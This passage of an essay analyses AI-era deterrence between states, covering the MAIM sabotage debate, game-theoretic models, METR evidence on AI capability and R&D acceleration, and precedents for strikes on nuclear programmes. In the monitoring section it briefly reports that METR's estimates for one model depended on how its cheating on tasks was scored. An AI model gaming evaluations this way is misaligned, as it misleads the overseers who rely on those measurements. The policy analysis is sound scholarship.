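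This is a good answer on attribution, but it exposes a more serious problem, which is that a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. A country with survivable nuclear forces can wait because it will still be able to retaliate later. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, argue that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. Rivals would therefore face more pressure to strike at once as a project neared success.

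MAIM also differs from MAD in what has to stay vulnerable. Under MAD, each side protects its weapons and leaves its cities exposed. Under MAIM, the AI project has to stay exposed, as a city does, but it is also the source of the power that rivals fear, so protecting it from a surprise attack would weaken the deterrent.

### Unclear red lines

AI progress is a series of small steps, unlike a missile launch, which is a distinct event. A country could gradually enlarge its data centres and automate more of its research without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", a term from older debates about deterrence.

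Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated AI research would come dangerously late, because a developer that crossed it might gain a decisive advantage soon afterward. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so limiting AI research ability would restrict much ordinary software development. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training.

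Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying a threshold, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. If diplomacy failed to make a limit clear, a small act of sabotage could do so.

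An unclear limit probably deters cyberattacks better than it would deter a bid for AI dominance. A state can stay well within an unclear limit on cyberattacks by not launching any, but an AI company that keeps improving its products moves closer to the limit even if it has no plan to cross it. If a government learns where the limit is only when a rival sabotages one of its projects, deterrence has already failed once.

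Abecassis would instead place the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which other states could monitor more easily. But countries would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the limit would restrict companies whose projects were still harmless.

### Seeing a project in time

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He identifies four difficulties:

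- Counting chips and data centres may give a poor estimate of progress, because better algorithms can make the same hardware much more useful.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Development takes place in many laboratories, often with several sites each.
- Spying on a rival to check its progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so the monitoring could itself cause a confrontation.

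If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a superintelligence project, it might attack without cause. If it missed a new model design, it might not respond at all. A state that is more afraid of failing to respond will accept a higher risk of attacking without cause. Schelling's reciprocal fear could also arise with sabotage in place of a nuclear strike. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first.

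Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but they blame this risk on the race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would spy on each other and prepare to disrupt each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the inspections and regular talks MAIM recommends would make mistakes less likely.

They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But a government that has publicly threatened to sabotage certain projects may find it harder to ignore an unclear warning, since doing nothing could make its threat look empty. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoia.

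Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need information from those inspections to know which project to threaten. The state could threaten broader targets instead, but this would look like blackmail and might make the rival less willing to cooperate.

### Projects that survive sabotage

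A data centre takes time to replace, but its owner can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a determined government could also spread training across several locations or put its computers underground. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

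Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Malicious software that damages hardware would have to affect many kinds of machine run by different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably reached only 11 percent of those it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress, though more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

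His argument depends on the difference between deterrence by denial, the threat to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment, the threat to inflict harm that outweighs the gain even if the action succeeds. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to a government. If obeying the red line meant giving up its entire AI programme, obedience and successful sabotage would both leave it with nothing, so it would have a reason to go ahead whenever sabotage might fail. Rehman and colleagues make this objection, saying that halting a programme is about as bad for a government as losing it to an attack.

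But MAIM allows ordinary AI development to continue. If that development is worth 30 to the government and a successful attack would destroy it too, the government does better to obey once sabotage has more than a 70 percent chance of working. If its rivals would also inflict a loss of 50 on other targets, the threshold falls to 20 percent. So a state whose sabotage is unreliable can still deter its rival, but only by threatening much broader harm. Abecassis considers this kind of punishment far more likely to escalate.

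*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government could no longer begin with a small attack and wait for a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. Protecting the project would use money and time that its developer could have spent on research. A government that protected its project while refusing inspections and negotiations would also reveal its aims, and its rivals could decide what to do next with less doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until states can agree on better controls. Delay may be enough for that purpose. The inference about aims is weaker, because a peaceful government that expected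 sabotage would also have good reason to protect its data centres.

### Retaliation by the target

The reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation addresses only the state making the threat, not how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

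In a hypothetical example, China would lose 100 if the United States came to dominate it, 5 if it sabotaged the American project and the United States accepted this, and 300 in a war. If *r* is the chance that the United States responds to sabotage with war, China's expected loss from sabotage is 300*r* + 5(1 − *r*). This is less than 100 only if *r* is below about 32 percent. If China would lose only 150 in a war, the threshold rises to about 66 percent. Both figures assume that the sabotage works. If it might fail, China would accept less risk of war.

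MAIM can therefore either deter a US race for AI dominance or fail to. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to accept sabotage, their threat is credible and gives the United States a reason not to race. If they expect sabotage to start a war, the United States can deter it and race ahead. The dangerous case is when each government thinks the other will back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that new norms will reduce this danger. They argue that a bid for complete dominance is itself aggressive, and that sabotage in response is a form of self-defence. Most people do not yet see it this way, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney are more doubtful, since governments today regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. The sabotaged country might reject the self-defence argument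 even if other countries accepted it.

### How likely is it?

The descriptive claim is true only if several uncertain premises all hold. In his IAPS essay, Delaney assigns probabilities to three premises, with the second and third conditional on the earlier ones. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state threatening sabotage.

| Premise | Probability | Main reason to believe it | Main reason to doubt it |
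|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly, but slowly enough for China to notice | Nuclear deterrence might survive, and officials may find the idea too speculative |
| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty later | China may fear retaliation or think it can catch up |
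| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Avoiding nuclear war matters more to Americans than dominance | American projects may survive, or leaders may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The figures are Delaney's personal judgements, based on published arguments and his own reasoning, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. At 80 percent each, it would be 51 percent. If Fearon's argument in the Perry World House collection persuaded someone to lower the probability of the first premise to 40 percent, it would be about 14 percent.

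Delaney's figures also suggest, though he does not emphasise this, that for every three attempts at MAIM that ended in an American concession, about two would end in a confrontation without one. The figures give a 42 percent chance that China expects to lose its power and carries out damaging attacks, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The attacks could be cyberattacks, so these are not estimates of the chance of war.

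Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks actually delay American AI, but a perfect deterrent would never require an attack. Although he recognises that the United States might decide not to race because it expected sabotage, his 25 percent estimate excludes this possibility. The probability that the threat of sabotage slows AI development may therefore be somewhat higher, even if each of his figures is right.

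### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

Root models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games in which sabotage is one of the choices. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to choose sabotage. These hypothetical payoffs, with A's first, have the same structure:

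| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each gains 1 by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they end with 1 each instead of 4.

This result supports the prediction that states would sabotage each other, but not the idea that the threat of sabotage would keep them peaceful. The two countries choose at the same time, so neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other does first, and in equilibrium both sabotage each other. The outcome is closer to the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes than to the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want.

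Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", which are destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the threat of later punishment made cooperation easier in the RAND model. If the first act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, as in that model, the countries in this example can keep cooperating whenever the discount factor is at least 0.25, which is a modest requirement.

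The other additions help explain how repetition could fail to preserve cooperation. If a wonder weapon raises the gain from one-sided sabotage from 5 to 10, the discount factor has to be at least 0.67 for cooperation to last. If a strike also leaves the victim permanently unable to respond, the attacker faces no later punishment and can get at least 5 in every round instead of 4, so no amount of patience will preserve cooperation. Repetition itself could also make matters worse if a country that gained an advantage in one round entered the next one stronger.

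Root's last extension adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and systems that do not do what their developers intend. These dangers could make cooperating on nonproliferation worthwhile for both countries. For example, suppose that each country's decision to compete through sabotage imposes an extra loss on both, and that this loss starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 per round. The loss exceeds 1 in the sixth round, and from then on each country does better to cooperate whatever the other does.

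As with a pause in the race, this result depends on whether one country's restraint reduces the danger even if the other shows none. It also depends on timing, because a danger that grows slowly could arrive too late to prevent a pre-emptive strike in an early round.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, proposes an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Some discoveries would need years of testing or manufacturing before they gave a country any military advantage. If so, no single moment would justify a preventive attack, and the more pressing dangers would be terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, attacks on infrastructure, and accidents in which developers lose control of a system.

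His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against shared dangers such as biological terrorism.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
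- It would protect and disperse its AI infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity, and prepare society to keep working during a disaster.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He wants a potential attacker to conclude that it could neither destroy the American AI programme nor escape retaliation. Under MAIM, by contrast, projects should remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

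Both arguments have merit. Protecting an AI project makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed, which gives a rival less reason to try one, but it also protects the technology that the rival fears. A missile submarine can reassure both countries because its main use is to retaliate, whereas a protected superintelligence project could still give its owner a decisive advantage. Mazarr's strategy therefore works best if progress is as gradual as he expects.

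Mazarr accepts that beliefs about progress could matter as much as its real pace, and that the United States and China do not trust each other enough to rely on promises alone. He hopes that better intelligence and greater resilience would still reduce the temptation to attack if one of them came to expect a sudden defeat. His third measure is harder to reconcile with reassurance, because two countries that are each determined not to fall behind may keep racing even if neither wants to win outright.

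Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal that relies less on gradual progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They too would make AI infrastructure more resilient, but they also want the country to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

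## How fast and how visibly AI capability shifts

The bargaining model needs a number that nobody has, which is how far a state's chance of winning a war will fall from one period to the next. Researchers measure something much further from war, the performance of AI models on tests. Writers on AI competition often run together four quantities that lie along the way:

- Model capability is what the best AI systems can do.
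- The gap is how far one country's systems are ahead of another's.
- Adoption is how widely armed forces and businesses use the systems that exist.
- The power shift is the resulting change in how well each side would do in a war.

AI capability, the gap between countries, and military power can each change without the others. If American and Chinese models both improve tenfold in a year, the gap between them may stay the same. A country with much better models gains little military power if its armed forces don't use them, and an army can become stronger without any new model by learning to use an existing one.

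### How fast models improve

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts.

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and recent progress looked faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts the old growth rate at about 3.3-fold a year and the new one at tenfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Over two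 years, horizons would grow about elevenfold at the original rate and 64-fold if they doubled every four months.

The pace has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative because METR already put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

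Outside analysts have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

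The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The steady rise in points and the exponential rise in horizons describe much the same trend. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the horizon (measured at 80 percent success). At that rate, 14 to 16 points a year is about three doublings, or one every four months.

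Scores on a single test can change far more abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that people can solve, the best score was about 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions. Scores can jump like this without a similar jump in the underlying ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes 67 percent.

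### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the AI labs themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

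The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

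METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

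Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. One company's pace could also double while Epoch's index grows more steadily, because the index tracks the best published models from any company.

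OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, raised their success rate from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that results were still uneven across types of work, with the agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

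Naam calculates that AI can complete tasks with an 80 percent success rate only up to a length of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks, but the difference is too large for that correction to explain.

Naam's figures are a good reason not to equate a long time horizon with the ability to replace a researcher, but they do not refute METR's finding about speed. An assistant that is reliable only on short tasks could still save a lot of time if each researcher ran several copies, and by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

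### The gap between rivals

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

A country can stay exactly four months behind its rival and still see the gap in capability grow if progress speeds up. If horizons double every seven months, a model that is four months ahead has a horizon about 1.5 times as long as its rival's. If they double every four months, its horizon is twice as long, and if they double every two months, it is four times as long.

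These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that METR examined three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

Two countries with equally good models would still differ in capability if one had many more chips. That country could run more copies of its model, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. Peter Wildeford suggests that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

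A lag of a few months is evidence against a lasting monopoly, provided that progress stays near its present pace and the follower keeps access to chips and ideas. Such a lag probably matters little for most weapons, because designing, building and learning to use them takes years. It may matter more in cyber operations, where a state could use a new model immediately. Four months might be enough to find weaknesses in a rival's networks before the rival used its own models to find and repair them. But a lead in AI models does not directly show whether a country could find the other side's submarines or survive its retaliation.

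### From capability to power

Figures on adoption are much rougher. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Customers are clearly adopting AI quickly, but we can't infer from a bank's spending on AI whether its country's armed forces have changed how they fight. Revenue depends on prices and competition as well as use.

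Slow adoption would usually spread a power shift over several years, which in the bargaining model makes peace easier to keep. Some military operations could still become possible quite suddenly. A cyberattack that needs all 20 of its steps to succeed would go from hopeless to likely to succeed, like the test score in the earlier example, even if the attacker's skill at each step rose smoothly.

The same arithmetic supports Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike. If the strike required 1,000 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of working. But as with the earlier calculations about mobile launchers, the steps might not be independent, and a flaw in the command system could let the attacker bypass most of them.

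### The gradual and sudden views

Some researchers now expect an intelligence explosion very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who thinks it will happen in 2027. Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article treats their statements as part of a trend towards more urgent warnings, although most people who worry about such risks still think the most extreme ones are more likely a few years away than a few months.

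Suppose a laboratory makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Whether this faster pace leads to an explosion in capability depends on how much each advance speeds up the next.

| Time for each further two years' worth of progress | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each advance doubles the pace | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Each advance adds half the historical pace | 12 months | 9.6 months | 8 months | 6.9 months |

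In the first row, the intervals shrink so quickly that they could never add up to more than two years, however many advances there were. In the second, progress also keeps accelerating, but four advances take about three years. Both laboratories start at the same speed, so we cannot use METR's estimate of a doubled pace to tell which row is closer to reality. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

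On the gradual view, progress will be hardest where success is difficult to check. Developers train models on coding and mathematics partly by having a computer mark the answers, but no computer can immediately mark the choice of a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers reported that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

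Part of the recent acceleration might also be temporary. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview made a large advance because it belonged to a new class of bigger models. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. Later evidence from METR shows that Anthropic's faster pace had continued for about a year, so the new model class is less likely to be the full explanation.

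Mazarr's forecast of many small and uneven steps is easier to defend for military power than for model capability. A laboratory could go through a capability explosion in months, while armies took years to use the results. This delay would give rivals more time to respond, unless they expected to be unable to respond once the explosion was over. A government considering a preventive attack has to act on the power shift it expects, so it might attack well before its rival's armed forces had changed.

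### What a rival can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that governments could follow each other's progress through the computing power and energy their developers use. But she also notes that much of the progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. METR's findings support her caution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that only counted chips could have missed it.

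The three internal models show that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but a rival that tested only published models might have missed this too. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Anthropic finished training the three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

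Laboratories can choose to reveal more. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, accepting that competitors would see its progress more clearly. But perplexity alone would be a poor guide. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came at later stages of training.

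Two governments could also disagree about a model they had both tested. METR's time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. Public measurements may arrive late, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models.

Secrecy accounts for only part of this uncertainty. Even with access to Anthropic's data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Spies who stole every document would face the same difficulty. A government might sincerely tell its rival that no explosion was under way and be wrong.

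### Whether faster progress could be safer

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do, what they intend or where their limits are. States that cannot distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst and build up their own forces. They may eventually decide that striking is safer than falling behind. As a precedent, she cites the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving faster through the period before AGI could make relations more stable, provided that states can observe each other's progress.

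She also expects AGI itself to help, because it could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders of consequences they had missed. States could agree on how to test the simulations and present the results without sharing their systems. If rivals' forecasts became more alike, each would be less likely to misread the other.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger because competitors neglect safety and security to gain an advantage. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The editors add that competitive pressure may also make transparency, on which Kreps's argument depends, less likely. Kreps recognises this difficulty and describes transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides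 may be at a disadvantage.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI has released data that helps its competitors, while Anthropic has withheld data to avoid helping its own. Both are American companies, and a government in a military race would have stronger reasons for secrecy. As Kreps points out, open-weight models let rivals examine the same system, but they are not the most capable models.

Even complete transparency would solve only part of the problem. Kreps is right that misunderstanding can cause a war, but the commitment problem can cause one even when both sides understand each other perfectly. If Chinese leaders could see clearly that the United States was six months from a decisive strategic advantage, they might conclude that they had to act. AGI's forecasts might help the two sides find a settlement, but they would not bind the United States to keep it, and they would become available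 only once the power shift was close or already under way.

Faster progress also makes information go out of date sooner. Suppose a government's estimate of its rival's time horizon is six months old. If horizons double every seven months, the true figure is now about 1.8 times the estimate. If they double every four months, it is about 2.8 times the estimate, and if they double every two months, it is 8 times. Acceleration would shorten the ambiguous period, but each month of it could be more ambiguous unless monitoring improved at least as quickly.

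The case for speed is also weaker if AGI is close. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so faster development might have spared the world a decade or more of suspicion. If Brundage's forecast is nearly right, faster development could shorten the ambiguous period by much less, and it would take away months that rivals need to agree on what they will show each other.

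## Whether states would attack a rival's programme

Governments have had to decide before whether to destroy a dangerous technology that a rival was still developing, usually without knowing how close it was to completion. The technology was nearly always nuclear. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes many plans that governments seriously considered but dropped. These cases are the closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI programme, although very few of the targets could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

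### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical tests showed that such cases were more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. They argue that each of these makes a rival's bomb more frightening. They found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

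The result on past fighting is unlikely to be due to chance, because the estimate is 2.8 times its standard error. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8 on the model's scale. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and obtained the same estimate. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not test the original judgements about which plans were serious enough to include.

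The finding on retaliation is surprising and does not fit well with Fuhrmann's own account of the cases. He writes that American officials held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. India dropped a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and George W. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 partly because he expected a severe backlash.

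The two may be compatible, because the data include plans as well as attacks. A government that planned an attack but abandoned it after weighing the likely harm to itself appears in the data alongside one that attacked. The expected harm to the attacker may therefore have little effect on which programmes a government considers attacking, but a large effect on which ones it attacks. If so, the statistical result is much weaker evidence that a nuclear power would ignore the risk of retaliation.

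The three conditions point to the United States as a potential attacker more than to China. The two countries fought in Korea, their foreign policies differ widely, and China is the autocracy. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building the bomb or built it. Writers on AI mostly imagine the reverse, with China sabotaging an American project. The record contains few cases of an autocracy targeting a democracy's programme, though Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967 and Pakistani officials considered striking Indian installations in 1984.

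### Four programmes and their attackers

| Programme | What the other side knew | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (the United States considered an attack) | That a bomb was near, but not exactly when or of what kind | None | None |
| Iraq, 1981 (Israel bombed a reactor) | Where the reactor was, who supplied it and that it was not yet running | Disputed | None from Iraq at the time |
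| Iran, around 2009–10 (the Stuxnet computer worm) | How the control systems at one enrichment plant worked | Estimates run from almost nothing to about two years | Cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, which American officials blamed on Iran |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel and the United States bombed several sites) | The main sites and the size of the uranium stockpile, but not whether Iran would build a bomb | Early American estimates ran from a few months to two years | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

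President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options Kennedy's officials considered included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. Kennedy had an envoy seek Moscow's cooperation, without success. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. They had therefore misjudged which plants mattered most, and an attack might have started a war without stopping China from building the bomb.

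The Chinese case also suggests that states can overestimate the most important number in the bargaining model, the expected fall in a state's chance of winning. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform the balance of power, but China kept a small arsenal for decades and the United States tolerated it. If the United States had attacked, it would have borne the full losses of a preventive war to stop a shift that was probably smaller and slower than the one it feared.

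Israel knew far more about the Osirak reactor than Washington knew about China's programme. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected it. Iranian aircraft had already damaged it slightly in September 1980. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was at war with Iran and poorly placed to retaliate. Libya tried to organise a raid on Dimona in response, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they missed.

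Historians disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme. It removed the most obvious source of plutonium, but Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped damage because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. An attack can therefore make later attacks harder, because the target learns to hide its work. A government that lost a large AI data centre would have the same reason to scatter its computers, and its rival would find the rebuilt programme harder to monitor.

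Osirak also raises a difficulty for proposals to make AI safer through inspections. The inspectors' presence did not protect the reactor, because Israel feared what Iraq would do with it later. Inspections can confirm how a government is using a facility today, but they can solve the commitment problem only if changing that use after expelling the inspectors would be slow or costly.

Stuxnet is better evidence for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder that supporters of MAIM describe. The worm changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and Iran had to replace about a thousand machines. The sabotage did not lead to war, but Iran repaired the damage and continued to enrich uranium. The later cyberattacks on American banks suggest that the target of covert sabotage may retaliate in kind.

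The attack of June 2025 was much larger. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States struck three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Its attack on the American base in Qatar was small and came after a warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years.

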